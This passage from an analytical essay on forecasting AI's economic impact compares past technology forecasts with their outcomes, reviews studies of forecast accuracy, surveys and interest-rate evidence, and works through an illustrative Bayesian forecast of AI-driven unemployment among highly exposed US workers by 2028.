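Most of the forecasts discussed so far now have a known outcome, or a partial one that shows in which direction they were wrong. The table lists them with the data available at the time and the stage each forecast was about, from a technology's capabilities to its effect on national statistics.

| Forecast | Step it concerned | Data at the time | Error so far |
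|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code within six months (Amodei, 2025) | Ability, and use inside firms | AI wrote 25% of Google's new code | Early, by four months or more at Anthropic |
| Up to $18bn of revenue in 2026 (Anthropic, early 2026) | Sales | $4.6bn in 2025 | Late, by about five months |
| $16bn run rate for three labs at the end of 2025 (421 forecasters) | Sales | An outdated run rate of $4.7bn | Late, by about five months |
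| Run rate of about $62bn in November 2026 (OpenAI) | Sales | About $50bn | Early; 1.25 times the outcome |
| Unemployment of 10–20% in one to five years (Amodei, 2025) | Jobs | 4.2% unemployment | One-year version early, five-year version open |
| AI beats radiologists in five to ten years, so stop training them (Hinton, 2016) | Ability, then jobs | Few tools, no job losses | Early on jobs, by at least five years on the shorter date |
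| Driverless cars for the public (seven company promises, 2012–2019) | From demonstration to service | Test drives, no market | Early, mostly by three to six years or more |
| 180 GW of solar in 2024 (IEA, 2010) | Installation | 38% yearly growth, falling prices | Late, by nine years |
| At least 825 GW of US nuclear power in 2000 (AEC, 1972) | Installation | 23 reactors ordered a year, rising costs | Early, by at least 26 years |
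| Internet traffic doubles every 100 days (UUNET, late 1990s) | Use | Traffic doubling each year | Early, by about ten years at the end of 2000 |
| Computers have changed the structure of the economy (Greenspan, 1996) | National productivity | Growth near its post-war low | Right direction, but no number or date |

Developers and outsiders each expected some changes too soon and others too late. The subject of a forecast is a better guide to the direction of its error than who made it. The forecasts that were too late were about products whose sales or installations were already growing fast. Most of those that were too early depended on a step nobody had yet taken, such as running a taxi service with no one at the wheel or a hospital with no radiologists.

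Fast growth doesn't reliably mean that the date in a forecast will be too late, though. Reactor orders, internet traffic and OpenAI's revenue were also growing fast when people expected too much of them.

Current data were most useful when they measured the outcome itself, such as radiologists' employment rather than the number of AI tools. The main exception is productivity in 1996, when Greenspan was right even though the official figures suggested otherwise. But only two of these forecasts concern jobs and one concerns national productivity, so the cases provide the least evidence about the outcomes planners most need to forecast.

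The errors range from months to decades, but they look more alike as a share of the forecast period, at roughly half or more in each case. Anthropic's forecast for the coming year was off by about five months. The IEA's 14-year forecast was off by nine years, Ford's five-year forecast by at least five years, and the AEC's 28-year forecast by at least 26 years. Short forecasts look accurate partly because they cover little time.

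### Why famous forecasts can't give a base rate

A forecast usually becomes famous because it was bold and badly wrong, or occasionally because it was bold and right, so these cases don't show that most technology forecasts are this bad. Cautious forecasts that came true, like Gill Pratt's about driverless cars, rarely get quoted. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes how people who disagree about whether long-range forecasting works list prescient forecasts or failures to support their side.

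Suppose experts make 100 forecasts, and 40 come true. If journalists remember one in ten of the successes and half of the failures, they will remember four successes and 30 failures. Anyone who calculates a base rate from the remembered cases will get 12% instead of 40%. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

Famous cases can still show how a forecast goes wrong, for example by confusing capacity with use. Finding out how often forecasts go wrong requires collecting them without regard to whether they came true, then checking them all.

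### Reviews of hundreds of forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and counted it as accurate if the average rating was "okay" or better. About 45% of the forecasts met that standard. About 80% did in computers and communication, compared with about half or less in every other field. The panel rated "pervasive business use of computers" highly and human hibernation very low.

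Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concluded that they probably expected 90–95% of the list to come true. If they had given every item a 90% chance, their average Brier score would have been

0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45

which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% each time.

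The 80% figure is a reason to take AI developers' capability forecasts seriously, since AI belongs to the field in which Kahn and Wiener did best. It is weaker support for impact forecasts, because most items on the list were predictions that a technology would exist or that people would use it, with no estimate of how many workers it would replace.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter test on about 300 forecasts. A forecast passed if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 passed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that about 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of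 longer ones did.

Almost none of the dated forecasts in the table of cases would pass this test, though Sergey Brin's promise of self-driving cars by 2017 would pass on a generous reading. More than a third of Fye's shorter forecasts passed, which suggests that the famous cases are much worse than average.

Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later applied the 30% rule to forecasts at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 761 checkable forecasts from 16 documents, mostly government reports, and managed to verify 435 of them:

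| Group of forecasts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 47 of 128 | 37% |
| The economy | 17 of 91 | 19% |
| Any subject, from numerical trends | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Any subject, from expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% |

Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found no decline in accuracy over longer horizons. Forecasts more than 20 years ahead succeeded 36% of the time, and ten-year forecasts 34%. The rule may partly explain this, because it allows a 30-year forecast to miss by nine years but a ten-year forecast by only three. Even so, the 37% success rate for long-range technology forecasts is more than twice the 14% in the earlier study. The choice of documents evidently can affect a hit rate as much as any characteristic of the forecasters.

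The low score for expert opinion is also weaker evidence against it than it appears, because nearly all of those forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study. That study was so loosely worded that it seemed to predict things that already existed, such as a portable rocket weapon. The larger samples do support the use of trends. A 2012 extension of Fye's study checked 1,055 forecasts and again found that numerical trends did better than opinion, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Tests of Wright's law on past costs also support using trends.

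Fye and colleagues found that experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. If that holds for AI developers, their predictions of what models will do deserve more trust than the dates they attach to them. But developers have more private information and more money at stake than most of Fye's experts.

Both studies found that forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late, which seems to contradict the many early forecasts among the famous cases. Selection probably explains some of the difference. The comparison also seems to leave out forecasts whose dates have passed without the event happening, all of which were too early, so the true balance probably leans further towards early than the studies suggest.

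Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Mullins' study, doubts that either study used a good baseline. Both compared forecasters with random guessing, but how good a 37% success rate is depends on how hard the questions were.

### Ability is easier to forecast than effects

Mullins' economic forecasts succeeded half as often as the technological ones. That may be partly because more than half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which did badly on other subjects too. But an older review, Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), found a similar gap. Americans' predictions from those years about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than their predictions about the technology itself. Under half of all the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so, and specific expertise made no difference to accuracy.

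Kott and Perconti's study shows how well forecasters can do when they predict only what technology will be able to do. They took 81 predictions about the military technology of 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each prediction on a scale from 0 to 1. A prediction counted as entirely true if any advanced country had a tested system, a product on sale or even an experimental version in use. The average score in the published version was 0.76.

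These forecasts looked 20 to 30 years ahead, yet they did far better than Fye's shorter-range ones. The forecasters may have been unusually good, but the scoring must account for much of the difference. A forecast counted as correct if there was one working prototype, so forecasters didn't have to predict how many armies would buy the technology. By that standard, driverless taxis arrived in 2020 at the latest, and most of the car companies' promises look much better. That standard is fair for a lab's capability forecast but far too generous for a forecast about jobs.

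None of these reviews covered predictions of human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. They compared the dates with one another but gave no overall hit rate, because many of the dates were still in the future. The most common prediction was that such a machine was 15 to 25 years away.

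Another often-cited finding from Armstrong and Sotala's paper, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, is wrong or at least unsupported. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that they had apparently taken a spreadsheet column to show who was an expert, when it recorded how people had reached their predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction.

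When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of the predictions from people working specifically on general AI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. Half of the predictions from people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists were for more than 75 years ahead. Lab leaders most resemble the people working on general AI. The data are sparse and can't show which group is right, but they fit the idea that people who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it.

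### What outsiders expect from AI

The best comparison between insiders and outsiders comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which works with Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for studying forecasting accuracy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about world politics. The survey took about eight hours, and only 3% of the experts invited completed it.

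| Group | Yearly GDP growth, 2025–29 | With rapid AI progress | Yearly GDP growth, 2045–49 | With rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

These are median forecasts, and for the years to 2029 they are almost identical across the groups. Economists expected modest growth even though they gave an average probability of 61% to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, including 14% for the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most tasks. The reason they gave most often was slow adoption, with electricity and personal computers as examples.

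Individuals disagree much more than the groups do. The economists' combined forecasts for growth to 2029 run from 0.7% at the 10th percentile to 4.6% at the 90th. Their 90th percentile for the late 2040s, assuming rapid progress, is 8.4%. The 10% growth in Amodei's description of the future is therefore above the range most economists consider likely, even if the technology arrives.

Karger and colleagues also estimated that the long-run disagreement was mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve. So even if a lab proved that its capability timeline was right, many economists would still reject its forecast of AI's economic impact.

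The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel on AI. In spring 2026 it asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Anthropic expected its "powerful AI" by early 2027. Some of that gap of 20 years or more comes from the wording, because "every" occupation is a harder standard than Anthropic's "most" scientific disciplines.

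Wording also caused a problem in the panel's first report. For one question, panelists estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best description of 2030. Expecting a fifth of the panel to choose rapid progress is not the same as giving rapid progress a 20% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

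None of the growth forecasts can be scored before 2030, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A few questions from the institute's 2022 tournament have resolved. On the best known, superforecasters, who are outsiders to AI, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so their Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1. One question isn't enough to establish who forecasts AI better, but the superforecasters' good record of forecasting world politics evidently didn't keep them from underestimating AI.

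Forecasts from large surveys of AI researchers have also been unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, so at least one of the two medians must be wrong by six and a half years or more, whatever the true date is. The median date for the full automation of labour moved by 48 years, so at least one of those medians is wrong by 24 years or more.

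### Interest rates as evidence

Survey respondents lose nothing if they are wrong, whereas investors lose money. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates therefore show whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. (Halperin also co-wrote the survey of economists.)

Chow and colleagues start from people's reasons for saving. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have little reason to save now and may prefer to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. If many people held either belief, lenders could demand more interest, which should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). Long-term real rates were low in early 2023, so Chow and colleagues concluded that investors expected neither outcome within the next few decades. They also found that, across countries,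 real rates had tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth.

The standard formula is

*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%.

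That version assumes people are certain about growth. If they aren't, a bond's price depends on the average value of its payout across the possible futures, and the payout is worth most to people in the futures where they are poorest. Suppose growth over the next 30 years will be either 2% or 10% a year:

| Chance of 10% growth | Real rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
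| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 11.0% |

Low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but they are consistent with investors giving it a 10% chance. Other influences can easily hide a difference of 0.3 points. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from about −1% at the end of 2021 to about 2.5% in October 2023, mainly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation.

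Critics have also questioned whether faster growth would raise interest rates. If the gains go to a few owners of AI companies, workers who fear for their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. Investors who expect explosive growth might have to wait many years for a bet against bonds to pay off, and those who expect extinction couldn't spend the profits. Borrowing to build data centres could raise rates even if the AI in them proved disappointing. And rates would hardly move if investors agreed with the economists in the survey, who expect growth of only 3.5% in the 2040s even with rapid AI progress.

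Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the idea in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by looking at US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors expect faster growth, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, that means investors came to expect slower consumption growth, or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. Some of the releases may have been less impressive than investors had expected, and with so few releases, other news in the same weeks could have affected the result.

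## How to weight the two: a worked forecast

Developers' timelines and economic data are easier to combine on a narrow question, because a forecaster can see where each applies. One such question is whether unemployment among US workers in occupations highly exposed to AI will rise by at least two percentage points relative to less exposed workers by the end of 2028. The probabilities in this forecast are illustrative, and anyone who disagrees with one can change it and redo the arithmetic.

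### Fixing the question

The forecaster has to choose a measure of AI exposure first, because the result depends on it. *All Quiet on the AI Front*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG) think tank, compared several measures. On two of them, unemployment had risen by 0.2–0.3 percentage points more among the most exposed workers. On the others, the difference wasn't statistically significant. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young people. A forecaster who waited until 2028 to choose a measure could probably find one that showed a larger rise among exposed workers and another that didn't.

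This forecast uses the 2021 measure of AI exposure that SIEPR used, which doesn't depend on any lab's usage data. It compares the most and least exposed fifths of workers in the government's household survey. The answer is yes if the unemployment rate rises by at least two percentage points more in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth between the last quarter of 2026 and the last quarter of 2028. On SIEPR's figures, the difference between the two groups' rates has changed by only −0.08 points since 2022.

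A fifth of the labour force is about 34 million people, so a two-point rise in their unemployment rate would put 680,000 more people out of work. That would raise the national rate by only 0.4 points but be a severe shock for the group. Anthropic estimated unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers at about 3%, and described a doubling to 6% as a "Great Recession for white-collar workers". If AI raised unemployment equally in both groups, the answer to the forecast question would be no.

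### Step 1: split the question

| Step | What has to happen | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | By the end of 2027, AI can do a large share of office work to an acceptable standard | Tests on real work, labs' capability forecasts |
| Product | Firms can buy it in a form that works with their own files and software | Application-layer revenue, repeat purchases |
| Adoption | Many employers use it to replace work, not just to assist workers | Business surveys, payroll records |
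| Aggregate effect | Those employers cut jobs or hiring enough to widen the gap by two points | Unemployment and job-finding rates by occupation |

The deadline for ability is a year before the question's deadline because a new model takes time to affect payrolls. The earlier example assumed a lag of ten months.

Developers know a lot about the first step and much less about the last two. The adoption evidence is also hard to interpret. SIEPR lists a Census Bureau estimate that about 20% of firms use AI, a household survey in which over 40% of workers use it at work, and a survey of executives that puts the share of employees above 80%. These surveys measure different things, and none of them shows how often AI replaces a worker.

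### Step 2: adjust the developer's date

In May 2025 Amodei expected companies to start using AI to do workers' jobs within about two years. For that to happen, the AI would have to be capable enough by about May 2027. One way to adjust this date is to divide how long earlier forecasts took to come true by how long the forecasters expected, then multiply the two years by the result.

| Forecast | Kind | Expected wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
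|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | Capability | 11 months | 11 months, by its own assessment | 1.0 |
| AI smarter than any human (Musk) | Capability | 24 months | At least 32 months | At least 1.3 |
| AI writes 90% of merged code at Anthropic | Capability | 6 months | At least 10 months | At least 1.7 |
| No need for new radiologists (Hinton) | Impact | 5 years | At least 10 years | At least 2 |
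| Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | Impact | 5 years | At least 10 years | At least 2 |

A ratio of 1.5 for capability forecasts would move Amodei's date to May 2028, five months too late for the ability step. The ratio would have to be 1.3 or less to meet the deadline. Suppose there is a 40% chance of that. Recent tests support a higher figure. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, though no model has met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task in its current test. If those results together are twice as likely if the ability arrives in time as if it doesn't, the odds rise from 40:60 to 80:60, or about 57%, which the forecast rounds to 60%.

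For impact forecasts, both ratios are minimums, so nobody can calculate an average. Doubling the longest wait in Amodei's unemployment forecast would move its deadline from 2030 to 2035, and the true date could be later still. But a forecaster shouldn't apply the impact ratio to the ability date, because the later steps already allow for slow adoption and the same delay would be counted twice.

The product step gets a probability of 80%. Labs are good at selling products, but privacy rules and companies' private systems could still stop AI from accessing the files it needs.

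### Step 3: update on the employment data

"Fast displacement" here means that employers start replacing workers on a large scale within about a year of getting a suitable product. "Slow displacement" means that they take several years or never do it. The forecast starts with a 50% chance of each.

Suppose the chance of seeing no effect by now is 0.5 if displacement is fast and 0.95 if it is slow. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.53, and the chance of fast displacement falls to

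0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 34%

The starting odds are even, so they cancel out. If a longer lag raises the first figure to 0.9, the chance falls only from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.95), or about 49%.

Using 0.5 means assuming that the AI that firms had installed by early 2026 could already have displaced many people, while using 0.9 means assuming that it mostly couldn't. The second assumption seems more reasonable, given how few freelance projects the agents of late 2025 could complete. The forecast therefore uses 49%.

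AI may also have had a visible effect already. Kaymak attributes the rise in unemployment among exposed workers to slower job finding, not to more people losing or leaving jobs. The Dallas Fed found that the job-finding rate of young people in the most exposed group had fallen by more than three percentage points since November 2023, which didn't look like an ordinary business cycle. Irwin and Brown report that the economy has lost about 700,000 white-collar jobs since April 2023 and gained 4.4 million other jobs.

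AI may explain only part of this. The Richmond Fed calculated that workers in highly exposed occupations account for at most about a third of the national fall in job finding. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) found that unemployment risk is typically 20–80% lower in exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some quarters of 2023–2025. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 was related to remote work.

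Suppose a forecaster decides that Kaymak's result is a visible effect after all. The chance of seeing one by now is 0.1 under fast displacement and 0.05 under slow, so the chance of fast displacement rises to 67%. But if other causes could easily produce the same pattern, the result changes the forecast much less. The two figures might then be 0.35 and 0.30, and the chance of fast displacement would rise to only 54%.

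### Step 4: combine the steps

The forecast needs two more probabilities. Suppose the gap has a 50% chance of widening by two points before the deadline if the product arrives in time and displacement is fast. Otherwise, it has a 3% chance of widening that much for some other reason.

The probability is only 50% because the household survey would miss many graduates who never got an office job, and because employers may wait for a recession to make cuts, as Goldman expects. A recession before 2029 could trigger those cuts, but it could also hit less exposed occupations harder, as the pandemic did, and narrow the gap.

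Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so they can be multiplied:

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.49 ≈ 0.235

0.235 × 0.5 + 0.765 × 0.03 ≈ 0.14

The forecast is about 14%, or one chance in seven. The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption (all illustrative) | Central value | Values tried | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability arrives in time | 60% | 30–90% | 8–19% |
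| Product follows | 80% | 60–95% | 11–16% |
| Starting chance of fast displacement | 50% | 25–75% | 8–20% |
| No visible effect by now, if displacement is fast | 0.9 | 0.5–0.9 | 11–14% |
| Gap reaches two points, if all this happens | 50% | 20–80% | 7–21% |
| Gap reaches two points otherwise | 3% | 1–10% | 12–19% |

Changing one assumption gives a range of 7–21%. Setting all of them to their least favourable values gives 2%, and setting them all to their most favourable gives 54%.

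The forecast is most sensitive to the size of the effect on jobs and least sensitive to whether a lag explains the calm data. This ranking partly reflects the ranges chosen, because halving any of the multiplied probabilities has the same effect on the forecast. But it fits Karger and colleagues' finding that experts disagree more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive.

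As a rough check, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14% chance and expected unemployment of 6% in that scenario, two points above the current rate. The answer to the question would be yes if unemployment rose by 3.6 points among the most exposed fifth and 1.6 points among everyone else, but no if it rose evenly. Most of the economists would therefore probably put the chance of a yes by 2028 below 14%.

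### How the weights change with the horizon and the question

If the deadline were the end of 2027, a lab's prediction about a model due that autumn would hardly matter, because firms would have no time to put the model to use. The steady employment data of 2026 would add little to a forecast for 2036, because they reflect models that firms will have stopped using long before then. For a forecast that long, the record of earlier technologies is the best guide to how long adoption takes.

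The table gives illustrative weights for labs' timelines (after adjusting for past errors), current economic data and the historical record, in that order.

| Question | One year | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab's revenue | 50 / 40 / 10 | 35 / 30 / 35 | 15 / 10 / 75 |
| Jobs | 5 / 85 / 10 | 20 / 45 / 35 | 30 / 10 / 60 |
| GDP | 5 / 80 / 15 | 10 / 55 / 35 | 25 / 10 / 65 |

Labs' forecasts get the most weight when predicting their own revenue next year, because labs know their customers' contracts and their own prices. Even then they get no more than half the weight, because OpenAI's forecast of its run rate turned out to be far off within two months. For jobs and GDP, labs' forecasts get more weight at longer horizons, because AI's future abilities matter more and current data matter less.

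Neither labs' timelines nor current economic data can settle a ten-year GDP forecast. Karger and colleagues cite one model in which AI adds less than 0.04 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the long run, and an OECD estimate of 0.4–1.3 points a year over ten years in highly exposed countries. Both estimates come from economists, and the second is at least ten times the first.

The weights also provide a shortcut for when there is no time to work through every step. Suppose the adjusted lab timeline suggests a 30% chance of the two-point rise, current data suggest 5% and the historical record suggests 10%. The deadline is about two years away, so the weights for jobs should be about halfway between the first two columns:

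0.125 × 30% + 0.65 × 5% + 0.225 × 10% ≈ 9%

That is below 14% but within the 7–21% range. A difference of this size is common when both methods use rough inputs, and is a reason not to report either answer to the nearest percentage point.

The right weights also depend on the decision. Sarma and colleagues recommend that safety and security measures respond to changes in what AI can do, while workforce policy can respond to observed effects such as displacement. A security agency and a labour ministry could therefore both be right to weight the same evidence differently.

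### Evidence that overlaps

The easiest mistake to make in step 3 is to update once for every study. Anthropic, SIEPR, the Budget Lab at Yale, and Fairlie and Wu all found little or no effect on unemployment or the mix of jobs. Treating these as four independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.53, would lower the chance of fast displacement from 50% to about 7%.

But all four use the same household survey, so if it misses displaced graduates, they all miss them. A common approximation for the number of independent studies that *n* overlapping ones are worth is

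*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With four studies and a correlation of 0.8, the answer is about 1.2. The chance of fast displacement would then fall only to about 32%, close to the 34% from a single study.

News coverage makes one source look like several even faster. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) and the PBS News article both reported the same government release. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, describes a Goldman Sachs analysis that counts 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023, along with the bank's August report and October memo. A reader who followed the coverage all autumn might remember several warnings from what was a single bank. The layoff count also depends on someone having blamed AI for each cut.

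Studies can also overlap less obviously by relying on the same lab's usage data. Edlich and Slok, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and McCrory all used Anthropic's records, so errors in those records could affect all their results. The choice of measure also matters a great deal. By Anthropic's own figures, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but Claude's observed usage covers only 33%. A forecaster should check at least one result against an exposure measure built without any lab's data.

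Averaging is also a problem when the forecasts are about different events. The 2023 survey's medians for high-level machine intelligence (2047) and the full automation of labour (2116) average to about 2081, which isn't a forecast of either event. The worked forecast uses the date for ability and the date for job losses in different steps, so there is no need to average them.

A forecaster can also split a question into too many steps. Multiplying eight probabilities of 80% gives 17%, which is too low if most of the steps are different names for the same obstacle.

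### Observations to fix in advance

Anthropic published its method for tracking unemployment before any clear effect had appeared, so that later findings would be more credible than an analysis designed after the fact. Forecasters can likewise write down in advance what they expect to see under each hypothesis and by when. The table does this for the end of 2027, starting from a 49% chance of fast displacement. All its thresholds and probabilities are illustrative.

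| Observation by the end of 2027 | Chance if fast | Chance if slow | Fast displacement, if seen | Fast displacement, if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment gap widens by one point | 35% | 5% | 87% | 39% |
| Exposed workers' share of California benefit claims rises by a fifth | 40% | 10% | 79% | 39% |
| Entry-level share of job adverts falls 15% below average in industries that use AI heavily | 50% | 20% | 70% | 37% |

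One point is roughly the smallest change in the gap that Anthropic thinks the household survey can detect. The second row uses unemployment insurance records, which Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues track with California's employment department in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026). Those records don't depend on the household survey, but they miss people who have never had a job. The shortfall in entry-level adverts was 3–8% in the year to June 2026, so it would have to grow a lot to reach 15%.

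These signs would often appear together, so a forecaster who saw all three shouldn't multiply their likelihood ratios. Using the strongest ratio and adding a little for the others is safer.

Fixed dates also stop people from explaining every miss by a lag. Someone who decides each December that the lag must be a year longer will stay near 49% indefinitely. With fixed dates, the chance of fast displacement falls to 39% if the gap hasn't widened by the end of 2027. Suppose suitable products are on sale by then, so that another year without a visible effect has a 40% chance under fast displacement and a 95% chance under slow displacement. If the gap still hasn't widened by the end of 2028, the chance of fast displacement falls to about 21%.

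Sceptics also need to put dates on their forecasts. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people should reconsider long timelines if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. Either development would raise the 60% probability for ability in this forecast, but it should not directly change the probability of fast displacement, because it would show what AI can do rather than how employers respond.

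### The objection that the inputs are guesses

Many of the inputs are guesses, and a formula doesn't make them more accurate. If all the guesses err in the same direction, the true chance could be far outside the 7–21% range. The procedure could even do harm if readers treat 14% as a measurement.

Anyone who has to make a decision is already guessing. A minister who waits for clear job losses before funding retraining is assuming either that such losses are unlikely or that there will be time to respond once they appear. Writing the guesses down lets other people see which one they disagree with and whether the disagreement would change the decision.

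The choice of guesses behind the forecast often doesn't change the decision. Suppose a state can spend $10 million now on retraining that would save it $200 million if the two-point rise happens. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of the rise is above 5%, and all the forecasts, which range from 7% to 21%, are above that. If the saving were only $20 million, the chance would have to be above 50%, which is higher than any of the forecasts. The guesses matter if the saving is around $100 million, because the threshold is then 10%, which is within the range. In that case, the state should first study how much employers would cut hiring, since that assumption changes the forecast most.

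One result in 2028 will prove little about whether this procedure works, but a forecaster can also test it on fifty smaller questions with deadlines of a few months. The forecaster can then calculate a Brier score and compare it with the scores from using labs' dates alone and from assuming that nothing will change. If the procedure doesn't beat both, the forecaster should change the weights or abandon the procedure.
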